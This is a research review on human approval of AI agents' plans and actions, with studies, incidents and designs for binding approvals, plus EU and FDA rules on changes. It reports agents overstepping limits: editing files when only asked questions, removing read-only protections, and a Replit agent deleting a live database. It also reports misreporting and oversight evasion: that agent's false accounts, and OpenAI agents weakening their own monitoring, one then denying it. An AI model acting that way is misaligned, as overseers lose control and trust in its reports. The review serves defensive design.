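|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 12% to 25% |
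| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 22% to 27% |
| Web navigation (Mind2Web) | 28% to 45% |
| Web navigation (WebArena) | 42% to 68% |

On household tasks, the agents followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. The exact rates are uncertain because the human judges agreed only weakly, but the decline with length is large enough to take seriously. The check allowed extra actions between steps, so an agent that followed the plan and also deleted something would have passed.

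A plan can also conflict with what a model tends to do. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix bugs using the program SWE-agent. Its standard plan is to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch. When the researchers removed the reproduction phase, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often did it anyway. DeepSeek-V3 often skipped phases of the standard plan. Repeating the plan every five steps made DeepSeek-V3 follow it more closely, and all four models fixed more bugs.

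Departing from a plan isn't always a mistake. Each model fixed a few bugs only when it had no plan. Liu and colleagues found that in these cases the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty test and then get stuck trying to pass it.

No person had approved the plans in either study. Felder and colleagues came closer to real use by having sixteen developers each review and accept two plans for changes to a bookmarking application. Each developer reviewed one plan in the plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and the other in Waypoint, the researchers' own tool. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without supervision. The researchers tracked the requests that developers had added during review, such as a particular test or a rule about how to build a feature.

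With the ordinary plan modes, the agents fulfilled 11 of 18 such requests. Six of the seven failures involved planned tests, final checks or delivery in stages. With Waypoint, which breaks a plan into parts with acceptance criteria, the agents fulfilled 31 of 33. The two sets of requests differed, so this comparison can't show how much Waypoint helped. Passing tests is poor evidence that an agent followed its plan, because all 32 results passed every test of the required behaviour, including one where the agent had stopped early and left out the planned web and mobile changes.

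### How often agents exceed stated limits

In another scenario from Lim and Neo, the simulated user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. The agent edited, created or deleted files in 6 of 100 sessions with GPT-5.6 Terra, 15 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 31 with Kimi K3. Many of these edits were minor. A human reviewer disagreed with the automated judge in some cases where the agent had changed only comments or documentation. Across all scenarios, severity averaged about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10.

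Ji and colleagues varied the wording of 69 kinds of software operations task, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. They tested five combinations of agent program and model, with confirmation prompts turned off. In 56% to 68% of the runs in which the agent acted, it affected the wrong target or went further than necessary. This was 27% to 46% of all runs, including those in which the agent asked a question or did nothing.

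Agents were more likely to act on the wrong target when the instruction was vague. When it named a unique target, agents that acted chose the wrong one 10% of the time. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", they did so 75% of the time. The tests used deliberately vague instructions, so these aren't rates for ordinary work. The results still suggest that a reviewer should reject a plan step like "remove the stale files" until the agent lists the files.

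In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real-world coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38% of these episodes and gone beyond the task in 10%. About nine in ten episodes took extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust, but caused no irreversible damage. These figures exclude deviations that developers fixed without comment or never noticed.

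*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures described in Reddit complaints into 23 categories, such as overstepping the authority a user had granted or misrepresenting what the agent had done. The posts don't show how often such failures happen, because people tend to post about unusual or frustrating experiences. In a separate survey of 73 users, the failures that participants rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

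### Two incidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the software platform Replit. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Lemkin said the agent then produced false reports and data and claimed recovery was impossible. Replit did recover the data, according to the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

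In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's internal safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent later denied doing so. The agents were working on internal coding tasks, and OpenAI did not consider the incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

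The deletion at Replit was an added step, while OpenAI's agents interpreted their instructions too broadly. In both cases, an agent also gave a false account of events. A comparison with the plan should therefore use a log that the agent can't write to or switch off, not the agent's own summary.

### Approving the whole plan or each step

Someone who approves a whole plan can see how the steps fit together and notice if one is missing. The agent can then work for hours without interruption. But the plan is a forecast, and people often read it quickly. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans or limited how long they spent on them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the result later. One said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes.

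Better presentation may help, but it can also make people more confident without improving their understanding. Developers who used Waypoint were more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did not score significantly better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. Review and revision also took them longer, an average of 18 minutes instead of 8.

Approving each step lets the person see the actual command and its target, so they can catch added steps and changed targets before any harm is done. Omissions are much harder to catch, because a skipped step produces no request. Requests that look harmless individually may also be harmful in combination, and frequent prompts tire people.

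Evidence is mixed on whether agents that stop to ask take fewer unrequested actions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran the 500-scenario benchmark mentioned earlier. OpenHands, which asks whether to continue, took unrequested actions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for three more permissive agent programs. But *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up benchmark, reports its highest rate, 57.2%, for OpenHands with the model GLM-5. An agent program that asks for permission may therefore offer little protection with some models.

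Anthropic says that in its own tests, auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. Even if other researchers confirm this, an automated safety check can't replace comparing the agent's actions with the approved plan, because an agent can skip an important step without doing anything dangerous.

### Showing amendments as differences

A person can approve the whole plan once and then decide only on changes to it. If the October statement is missing, the software can show the bookkeeper the proposed amendment:

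```
  C: Mark the duplicates in the spreadsheet.
- D: Check the total against the suppliers' October statements.
+ D: Check the total against the purchase orders.
  E: Email the spreadsheet to the bookkeeper.
```

The bookkeeper has to judge only one line. If they agree, the software stores the new text as version 2 and compares later actions with it. The assistant can continue with steps that don't depend on the decision, but E has to wait.

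*An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) describes a system that identifies conflicting constraints and proposes a change when its planning software finds that no plan can meet the requirements. The system plans again only after the user approves the change.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) adds two checks. Before carrying out a plan, the agent looks for ambiguities that could affect the result, and it must ask about any it can't resolve before starting work that depends on them. Before reporting, it reviews any material adjustments it made during the work. These checks can prevent honest misunderstandings, but an independent log is still necessary because the agent reviews itself.

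### Fixed limits

A person can approve limits and let the agent choose its own steps within them, instead of approving every step. In the laboratory system described in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an agent proposes a series of experiments on an instrument. The approval card shows the objective, the sample wells the agent may use, the number of injections it may make and the method. Once a person approves, the agent chooses experiments without asking again, and software checks each submission against those limits.

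This suits work whose later steps depend on earlier results, where a fixed list of steps would soon be out of date. For the bookkeeper, the limits might be one folder, one email recipient and no payments.

Such limits can stop an email to a supplier, but they won't show that the assistant skipped checking the total. The agent must also not be able to remove them. In Lim and Neo's read-only test, agents often removed the protection with ordinary commands for changing file permissions.

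### Mandatory stops

Even in an approved plan, some steps deserve a separate decision because nobody can undo them, such as deleting the only copy of a file, paying an invoice or sending an email outside the company. Ji and colleagues recommend requiring confirmation for irreversible or broad actions, and keeping a person involved when an agent changes systems that many services share, such as those that route traffic.

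The program around the agent should impose these stops, since the tested agents were barely more cautious when more was at stake. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained, and in 64.0% when it would have affected shared or live systems.

In the bookkeeper's plan, the assistant could carry out steps A to D freely within one folder and stop before E. The software would then show the bookkeeper the recipient and the finished spreadsheet. If the bookkeeper approves, the software still has to make sure the email it sends matches what it showed.

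## Checking an approval again when the action runs

After the bookkeeper approves an email or a payment, the software still has to carry out that action and no other. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, that let an AI agent product do something outside an approval. In twelve, nothing had changed after the approval. The product ran something the approval had never covered, such as a command with arguments that the prompt hadn't shown. In the other five, something did change, such as the content of an approved script, and the product still accepted the old approval. The Cursor flaw that let a colleague swap an approved command is one of these five. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, OpenClaw, so the collection is weak evidence of how common such flaws are in other products.

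### One payment from request to bank

Suppose the assistant asks to pay an invoice from a vendor called Lindner. Software that the assistant can't alter then takes these steps:

1. It looks up what the request refers to and writes out the full action: pay €480 for invoice 118 from the office account to Lindner's account, with the account number.
2. It shows the bookkeeper a card built from those values.
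3. When the bookkeeper approves, it stores the full action, its hash, the conditions (Lindner isn't blocked and the invoice is unpaid), a unique approval number and an expiry time 15 minutes away.
4. When the assistant asks to go ahead, it compares the hash of the requested payment with the stored one. It also checks the conditions, the expiry time and whether the bookkeeper has withdrawn the approval.
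5. It marks the approval as used.
6. It sends the stored payment to the bank and records the reply.

| What happens after the approval | What stops it |
|---|---|
| The assistant changes €480 to €840 | The hash comparison |
| The company blocks Lindner | The check of the conditions |
| The assistant asks for the same payment twice | The mark that the approval is used |
| The assistant waits until the next day | The expiry time |
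| The accounting system also sends an email that nobody approved | None of these steps |

The same approval has to pass every check. Suppose Lindner corrects the invoice after the bookkeeper has approved it, and a manager approves the corrected version but then withdraws that approval. A badly written program might check separately whether a valid approval exists and whether anyone has approved the current version. Both checks succeed, because the bookkeeper's approval is still valid and the manager approved the current version. But no valid approval covers the corrected invoice. Santos-Grueiro prevents this mix-up by labelling each piece of evidence with the approval it belongs to.

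The software marks the approval as used before it sends the payment because it might crash between the two steps. If it paid first, it could restart, find an unused approval and pay again. With this order, a crash can leave the invoice unpaid, but the software won't pay it twice.

The bank's reply can also get lost. *HGC* (Majid, 2026), a design for keeping control of approvals when a company switches AI providers, describes such a case with a purchase order. The connection fails after the software sends the order, so nobody knows whether the supplier received it. The company then switches to another agent, which proposes the same purchase under a new identifier. A rule against using an approval twice wouldn't catch this, because the new request looks like a separate order. In Majid's design, the software records the outcome as unknown and holds back any conflicting order until it finds evidence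 of what happened, for instance by querying the purchasing system. Majid has not yet reported an implementation or any measurements.

### Seven requirements and ten runtimes

Kodathala and colleagues set seven requirements for approving an agent's actions:

- The agent can't produce, answer or reuse the approval itself.
- The approval covers the exact effect, through its hash.
- It works once and expires.
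- Trusted software builds the display from the action, and different actions look different.
- An outsider can verify the approver's signature.
- A standing permission covers only the arguments the user approved, except for fields the user has explicitly left free within a limit.
- The agent can't obtain approval by sending a flood of requests.

They then audited ten agent runtimes, running test programs against nine and reading the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. To test the second requirement, they tried to change an action after its approval. A runtime passed if neither calling its resume function nor editing its saved data could change the action. It passed in part if the action could be changed only by editing the saved data. They could measure this for eight approval mechanisms.

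| Result | Approval mechanism | What the test found |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | OpenAI Agents SDK | Rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ |
| Passed | AutoGen's code approval | Runs exactly the approved code |
| Passed | MCP Python SDK | Keeps the arguments on the server |
| Partial | Google ADK | Someone who can edit the session data can change the arguments |
| Failed | LangGraph, Agno | Run whatever arguments the saved state contains on resuming |
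| Failed | Pydantic AI | Runs the arguments in a message history that the caller supplies |
| Failed | CrewAI's approval hook | A later hook can change the arguments (low severity) |

Five runtimes also did not reliably limit each approval to one use. They recorded an approval's use in the run's saved state, so restoring an earlier copy of that state made the action run twice. A separate record of used approval numbers that a rollback doesn't change would prevent this.

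The audit covers each runtime's standard approval function. A careful developer can close several of the gaps, for example by letting only a trusted service resume a run. The audit does not cover Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. The researchers wrote test procedures for these three but did not run them.

Santos-Grueiro tested a different failure in LangChain, a popular library for building agents. The requested action stayed the same, but someone withdrew the approval or changed the underlying record while the run was paused. LangChain resumed without checking for either change. In 23 runs that reached such a change, it carried out all 28 writes that were no longer authorised. In matching runs with a check added before each write, the software blocked all 28. The model couldn't have prevented these errors, because it had no turn between the change and the write.

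### What a better display can and can't do

The hash comparison protects the bookkeeper only if the card describes the payment correctly. In the experiment with 15 language models described earlier, Kodathala and colleagues generated the card from the action itself, which raised the share of bad requests refused from 30% to 98%. The weakest model refused 90% of them.

The card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, while they refused none when they read the agent's description. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the models' stated reason was a flaw in the test materials, which contained placeholder text instead of a real report. Without those 88, the refusal rate would have been about 2%. A card that shows more detail gives an approver more to object to, so designers should test it on ordinary requests as well as bad ones.

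No human subjects took part, but some agent products already use a model to approve actions, and for them the results are directly relevant.

An approver can accept a harmful action even when the card is accurate. The models did worst on cards where the agent had replaced a value with another plausible one in plain view, refusing 88% of them. If the assistant proposes to pay an invoice that the company disputes, the card will show the right amount and payee, and every hash will match. To prevent the payment, the bookkeeper has to know about the dispute, or the software has to include it among the conditions.

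In further tests with simulated approvers, showing the card on a separate phone gave no measurable benefit over a trusted display on the agent's own computer. The tests did not include an attack on that computer's display, the situation in which a phone would help most.

### Facts that change while an agent works

An agent can also act on outdated information when no approval is involved. For example, it might read a vendor's account number from a shared file and send a payment to that account a few seconds later, after a colleague has corrected the number. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, to study this problem. They examined the tool calls needed for 66 simulated tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. In 56 of the tasks, an early call read something that a later call assumed was unchanged. These tasks are exposed to the problem, but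 the count doesn't measure how often the information would change between the two calls.

They tried three defences with the model GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage such sequences reduced the number of exposed plans from 55 to 53.
- An automatic monitor looked for risky pairs of tool calls. It recognised 25% of the exposed sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, but only 14% in the agent's own plans.
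- Combined tools performed both calls as one operation. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three defences, the share of runs containing a flawed sequence fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. On 66 tasks, the first drop is from about eight runs to five, which could easily be chance. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 exposed plans the researchers had counted by hand. It may include only the sequences that the monitor recognised, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. The shorter gap is the stronger result, and it came from changing the tools rather than the agent's behaviour.

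Models newer than GPT-4o make similar mistakes. Santos-Grueiro told five models that they could make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, then withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions partway through the task. Without notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. A timely notice reduced these numbers to one and zero. When the models instead had a tool for checking the current status, GPT-5.6 Sol usually used it and made only two unauthorised changes, but Sonnet 5.5 still made 22.

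Retrying doesn't help much when a tool returns outdated data. A timeout produces an error that the agent can react to, but an old account number looks like any other account number. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) gave agents faulty tool responses and tested ways to recover. For the weakest of five agents, retrying raised success after some timeouts from 30% to 100%. When a tool returned outdated data, the same agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whatever the remedy.

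The change can even happen within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies cases where a browser agent chooses a button and the page changes before the agent clicks.

### Making the last check part of the action

A program that checks the conditions and then acts has created another gap, however short. If the record is in a database, the program can close it by putting the conditions into the command that makes the change:

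```
UPDATE invoices
SET status = 'paid'
WHERE id = 118
  AND status = 'unpaid'
  AND vendor_blocked = false;
```

The database checks the conditions and changes the record as one operation. If the vendor has been blocked, the command changes nothing.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared conditional commands with a separate check before the write on 16 kinds of infrastructure operation, such as deleting a file or granting access. They deliberately changed the record between the check and the write. Checking first and not checking at all both led to unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, which were all the trials where the change had made the action unsafe. Conditional commands led to no unsafe writes.

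When changes arrived at random times instead, a separate check allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. Without a check, unsafe writes occurred in 66% of attempts in one of the busiest settings. A separate check therefore prevents most accidents, but it protects much less against someone who can time the change.

A conditional command can still miss a change in another table. Suppose the company keeps its blocked vendors in a separate list, and a colleague is adding Lindner at the moment of payment. The command may read the list before the colleague's change takes effect. Zheng and colleagues tested the same problem with a program that deletes a file while another program adds a reference to it. A command that also checked the list of references still deleted the file in all 100 overlapping trials. When both programs had to take the same lock first, the deleting program waited,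 found the new reference and never deleted the file. This added about 0.2 milliseconds to the median time.

Some databases give each record a version number, so the command can be set to run only if the number is the same as the one shown at approval. The software should take the approved number from its own log. When it used the number supplied by the model, 4.9% of decisions in one set of tests led to unsafe writes. Models sometimes wrote a different number from the one they had read, and that number happened to match the changed record.

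None of this works directly when one service keeps the approvals and another makes the payments. Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation, which permits one exact action once and expires after a short time. The payment service uses up the reservation in the same operation that makes the payment. If the reservation lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is accurate to within ε, the payment can happen no later than

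τ + 2ε

after the approval service issues the reservation. With a lifetime of 10 seconds and clocks accurate to half a second, that is 11 seconds. If the bookkeeper withdraws the approval during that time, the payment can still go through. A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but makes more valid payments fail. In one overloaded test setup, almost no reservation that lasted 100 milliseconds was used in time.

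An outside bank may not accept such reservations. The company's software can then only check as late as possible, which still leaves a small gap between the check and the action.

The wording of a refusal affects how often an agent retries the blocked action. Zheng and colleagues gave four small open models different explanations after blocking an action that had become unsafe. The models retried it in 48.2% of cases when told only that the version had changed and given a possibly outdated copy of the record, and in 1.6% when told which condition had failed and the current value. For the payment, "Lindner was blocked at 10:12" is therefore a better message than "version conflict", though the software still has to check every new attempt.

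### Checking what the action left behind

All the checks so far concern the action that the assistant requested, but a system can do more than anyone asked. A database may contain a *trigger*, a rule that makes further changes automatically whenever a certain record changes. *Beyond Approved Actions* describes EffectMatch, a program that compares the lasting result with the approved one before saving it. In the paper's example, someone approves changing the status of invoice 4711, and a trigger also creates a notification:

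```
Approved:  invoice 4711: pending → paid
Observed:  invoice 4711: pending → paid
           new entry in notifications
```

EffectMatch ties the approval to its source, the current state of the task, the version of the plan and a single execution. It marks the approval as used before anything takes effect, then runs the command in a database transaction, a group of changes that the database can still undo. While the transaction is open, EffectMatch collects every change it can observe and compares them with the approved result. If they match, it saves the changes. In this example they don't match, so it undoes both changes and the invoice stays pending. It also records the decision, so that a later step doesn't treat the command's success message as proof that someone paid the invoice.

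EffectMatch was tested on 12 simulated business tasks, such as cancelling part of an order. The correct result of each task was worked out beforehand, and the tests then introduced faults, such as a missing change or a refund that was too high. EffectMatch saved all 36 correct results and rejected all 117 wrong ones. A conventional program that undid changes only when a tool reported an error saved all 117 wrong results. In 27 of 36 runs with a repeated write, the final result was still the approved one, and EffectMatch accepted it.

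On a larger set of 206 tasks, EffectMatch again saved every correct result and no wrong ones. The approved result came from an earlier correct run of the same task, so the test shows that the comparison works, but not that a company could specify the right result in advance. Doing so is easy for a status change but may be impossible for a task with many acceptable results, such as drafting a contract.

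Each approval also had to be tied to one execution. When the researchers removed this requirement, the program accepted all 45 runs that used an approval meant for a different execution. The results of those runs were still correct. When the researchers removed the single-use rule, reusing an approval repeated the action's effect in all 20 trials.

The checks added about one millisecond to a typical simulated task. EffectMatch can also verify that it observes or blocks every way a database command could cause lasting changes. This raised the median time for one operation from 13 to 29 milliseconds, which hardly matters after a person has spent minutes on an approval. Preparation is the larger burden, because someone has to register the tables, triggers and permissions that EffectMatch watches. It can't detect side effects outside what has been registered.

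EffectMatch also can't hold a bank transfer open for inspection. For services like bank transfers, it can limit what it sends, compare the service's records with the approval afterwards, and stop later steps if they differ. If the money has gone to the wrong account, the company has to ask for it back, and that request needs its own approval.

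## Deciding which changes need a new approval

A hash comparison can show that something has changed since a person approved it, but not whether the change matters. The simplest policy is to cancel the approval after every change. This stops anything altered from running under an old approval, but people have to review corrected commas as well as new payment limits. The alternative is to cancel the approval only after a material change, meaning one that could have altered the decision. However, the test for materiality can be wrong, and someone who wants to avoid a review can shape a change so that the test treats it as immaterial.

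Whether such a test is worth using depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose an organisation's tools change 100 times in a quarter, 4 changes are material, and each request for approval takes €5 of staff time. A program sends 20 changes to a person, including 3 of the 4 material ones, and lets the other 80 through, which saves €400 but misses one material change. If a person would have caught all four, the program saves money overall only if the missed change costs less than €400. That may be true of a reworded help text, but probably not of a change to who gets paid. The same organisation can therefore cancel approvals after every change to some tools and use a test for others.

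### A payout that rises after approval

Bhadane and colleagues give the example of an insurance claim. An agent may approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one of $4,800. Before the insurer pays, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, an amount that requires a senior colleague's approval. The first approval was valid when the agent gave it, but it doesn't cover the new amount.

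Their rule is to record the facts that a decision relied on, and to cancel only when one of them changes. For this claim, the record might contain:

| Fact | Value at approval |
|---|---|
| Estimated loss | $4,800 |
| Limit without senior review | $5,000 |
| Claims rules in force | Version 12 |
| Approver's authority | Payouts below the limit |
| Required evidence | Repair estimate received |

If the claimant reports a new telephone number, no entry changes and the approval remains valid. The $7,200 estimate changes the first entry, so the software withdraws permission to pay, applies the rules again and sends the claim to a senior reviewer. The software would also withdraw permission if the insurer cut the limit to $4,500, even though the claim had not changed.

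Suppose a later correction brings the estimate back to $4,800. A hash of the claim would match the approved one again, but under this rule the old permission stays cancelled because the log still contains the change, so the software has to decide again. This is stricter than comparing content, which seems sensible here because an estimate that rises by half and then falls back should be checked again.

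Checking the amount against the limit just before payment would also have stopped the $7,200 payout. The recorded facts help more when no payment rule covers the fact that changed. In the property application described earlier, a senior underwriter approved three departures from the guidelines, and an inspector then reported a fourth. The approver had the right authority and the property's value had not changed, so checking only those two facts would have missed the problem. The software detects it because the approval record lists three departures and the case now has four.

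Like the conditions attached to an approval, this list misses whatever nobody thought to include, and a missing entry lets an outdated approval stand. When it is unclear which facts a decision relied on, Bhadane and colleagues recommend widening the list or sending the case to a reviewer. A practical starting point is to record everything the approver's screen displayed and every rule the software applied. This list will cause some unnecessary approval requests because it includes facts that didn't affect the decision, but it misses less than a list written from memory.

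### A replay of 42 scripted cases

Bhadane and colleagues compared three policies by replaying 42 written case histories, 27 with a failure and 15 without. In 15 of the 42 cases, a later event made an approval invalid. They also built a stress set of five cases in which 10 to 20 irrelevant events followed each approval and no approval became outdated.

| | Never check again | Cancel on any change | Cancel when a recorded fact changes |
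|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated approvals found, out of 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Repeat decisions, main cases | None | 23 | 19 |
| Repeat decisions, stress set | Not tested | 74 | 0 |
| Needless cancellations, stress set | Not tested | 5 | 0 |

Both cancelling policies found every outdated approval. In the main cases, recording the relevant facts saved only four repeat decisions out of 23. The large difference comes from the stress set, which the researchers designed to produce it. Not every repeat decision goes to a person, because the software first applies the rules itself.

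Of the 23 actions that should not have gone ahead, 15 took effect when approvals were never rechecked, compared with 1 under the selective policy. In that one case, the facts changed after the software had correctly sent the action but before the action was complete. The selective policy sent 14 of the 43 proposed actions to people, instead of 5. One action that should have gone ahead needed a second decision because its amount had changed, even though it stayed within the same limit.

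The researchers wrote the cases, the rules and the lists of relevant facts, so the replay shows only that the software follows its design. It can't measure how often a real insurer's list would omit a relevant fact, or how many events in a real claim are irrelevant.

### Small changes that add up

Many tests of materiality use a threshold, and a series of small changes can pass one without limit. Suppose the bookkeeper approves a monthly payment of €1,000 to a supplier, and the software asks again only if the payment rises by more than 5%. The supplier raises it by 2% a month. If the software compares each payment with the previous one, it never asks. After ten increases the payment is

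€1,000 × 1.02¹⁰ ≈ €1,219,

which is 22% more than the bookkeeper approved.

If the software compares each payment with the approved €1,000, the third increase brings it to €1,061 and triggers a request for approval. If the bookkeeper approves, €1,061 becomes the new baseline, and the next requests follow the sixth and ninth increases. The software must therefore keep the last version a person reviewed as the baseline, even when it lets later changes through by itself.

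Model updates should also be compared with the approved version. The measure D from *RADE*, the share of saved test cases on which two versions produce different types of outcome, compares consecutive versions. If each of ten updates changes the type of outcome in 1% of the cases, the tenth version can differ from the approved one in as many as 10%. Replacing the previous version with the approved one in the formula makes D include these accumulated differences.

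Medical device regulation already works this way. In the United States, many devices reach the market through a 510(k), a notification showing that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Under archived advice from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), manufacturers could make some changes without a new 510(k), but had to compare the device each time with the one most recently cleared. AGG's *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*, a law firm's summary of the 2017 guidance, adds that manufacturers should assess multiple changes both separately and together. The trade magazine ODT calls the gradual build-up of changes "device creep" and describes the "letter to file", in which a manufacturer records a change and why it needs no new submission. Software that allows a change without a new approval could keep a similar record, so that a later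 reviewer can see which changes have accumulated.

Percentages can be added up in this way, but many changes have no common unit. A tool might gain an optional input in March, a longer description in May and a new server address in July. Regular human review, regardless of individual test results, covers such cases. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) similarly suggests periodically checking whether a series of minor updates to a regulated AI system has become a major one, but notes that the benefit must be weighed against the extra work.

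### Three triggers for model updates

For hosted models, Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing the vague phrase "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model again in full, and possibly reconsider its legal classification |
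| Behaviour | Answers to a large set of prompts drift beyond a calibrated threshold, or the model follows a required output format less reliably | Update the documentation |
| Component | Any change to parts such as the system prompt, safety filters, search, routing, tool access or the computation allowed per answer | Record and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger has no threshold, so a provider can't avoid it by keeping a change small. For example, it would have covered Anthropic's addition of an instruction to Claude Code in April 2026 to give shorter answers. But customers depend on the provider to report such changes.

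The other two triggers need thresholds. Abraham and Bucknall treat any numbers as illustrative and don't settle how to balance false alarms against missed changes. They also warn that providers may optimise for the reference tests while the model drifts in ways those tests don't measure. For example, a provider could train a model to refuse the known dangerous requests while it becomes more willing to answer new ones. Changing the tests regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, would reduce this risk but not remove it. Tests can also miss a change when nobody is optimising for them, as OpenAI's tests did when a GPT-4o update made the model more flattering.

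Another approach is to measure the work that went into a change instead of its effect. The European Commission's research centre, the JRC, describes both approaches for deciding when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one. Abraham and Bucknall note that the Commission's guidelines include an indicative threshold based on computation. Computation is easier to measure than behaviour, but a new system prompt can alter every answer without any training.

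A customer can adapt the three triggers without waiting for a law. When a component change is reported, the customer reruns the saved test cases. If behaviour measurably changes, a person reads the answers that differ. If the results are worse on something the approval relied on, the change needs a new approval.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains a legal test of materiality for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for recruitment and the safety components of some regulated products. The provider of such a system has to show in a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements, which cover matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. In the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* page, a change after release is a *substantial modification* if both of these conditions hold:

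- The initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects the system's compliance with those requirements, or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with its current user. Changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the provider must have assessed them at the time of the conformity assessment. It lists a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

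For most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the provider carries out the new assessment itself, without an outside assessor. Schnurr points out that the EU's general guide to product rules lets manufacturers reuse tests and documents for aspects that a modification doesn't affect, so the provider may not have to start from the beginning.

The definition already applies, but the requirements it refers to do not. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to these dates:

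- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment.
- 2 August 2028 for systems covered through product legislation, such as that on medical devices.

The same regulation uses a different phrase for systems already on the market by then. The Act will apply to them only if they undergo "significant changes in their designs" from that date on, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Article 3 doesn't define "significant changes", so providers face two tests with similar names. The rule also gives them a reason to avoid changing an old design, even to improve it.

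Schnurr illustrates the main test with a retailer whose AI system ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department starts using it to evaluate current employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds analysis of video recordings. These changes are likely to be substantial if the first assessment didn't anticipate them. Several smaller changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the system for every job it advertises.
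- It retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications.
- It lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using the vendor's own settings.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version.

When Schnurr wrote in June 2026, the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on which changes the test covers. Schnurr recommends that the test generally exclude routine updates, so that providers aren't afraid to improve their systems. The think tank CERRE published the paper with support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in that outcome.

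The test needs an earlier assessment to compare with, and general-purpose assistants usually have none. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its employees such an assistant. Personnel staff first use it to summarise CVs, and some later use it to compare candidates. The software is the same, but its use has moved closer to a high-risk purpose, and it is unclear when the company takes on a provider's duties. An ordinary approval record can reduce this problem by stating how the approver expected people to use the artifact.

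### Change control plans for medical devices

The FDA lets manufacturers seek approval for some future changes when they apply to market a device. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists what a plan should contain:

- The modifications the manufacturer intends to make to the AI software.
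- The methods for developing, validating and implementing them.
- An assessment of their impact.

Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a manufacturer with such a plan can update the software after clearance or approval without a new marketing application for each covered change. The guidance also describes which modifications still need a new submission. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance documents don't create legally enforceable duties.

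Suppose a manufacturer sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan allows it to retrain the software every three months on scans from additional hospitals. The developers must test each new version on 2,000 scans that they never use for training. The new version may replace the old one only if it finds at least 92% of strokes overall and at least 90% on each make of scanner.

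| New version | Strokes found overall | Worst result on any scanner | Can the manufacturer release it under the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94% | 91% | Yes |
| Second | 95% | 86% | No |
| Third, which also flags tumours | 94% | 91% | No, because the plan covers only retraining |

The second version has the best average but would miss more strokes at some hospitals. The manufacturer might be tempted to release that version if it could choose the criteria after seeing the results.

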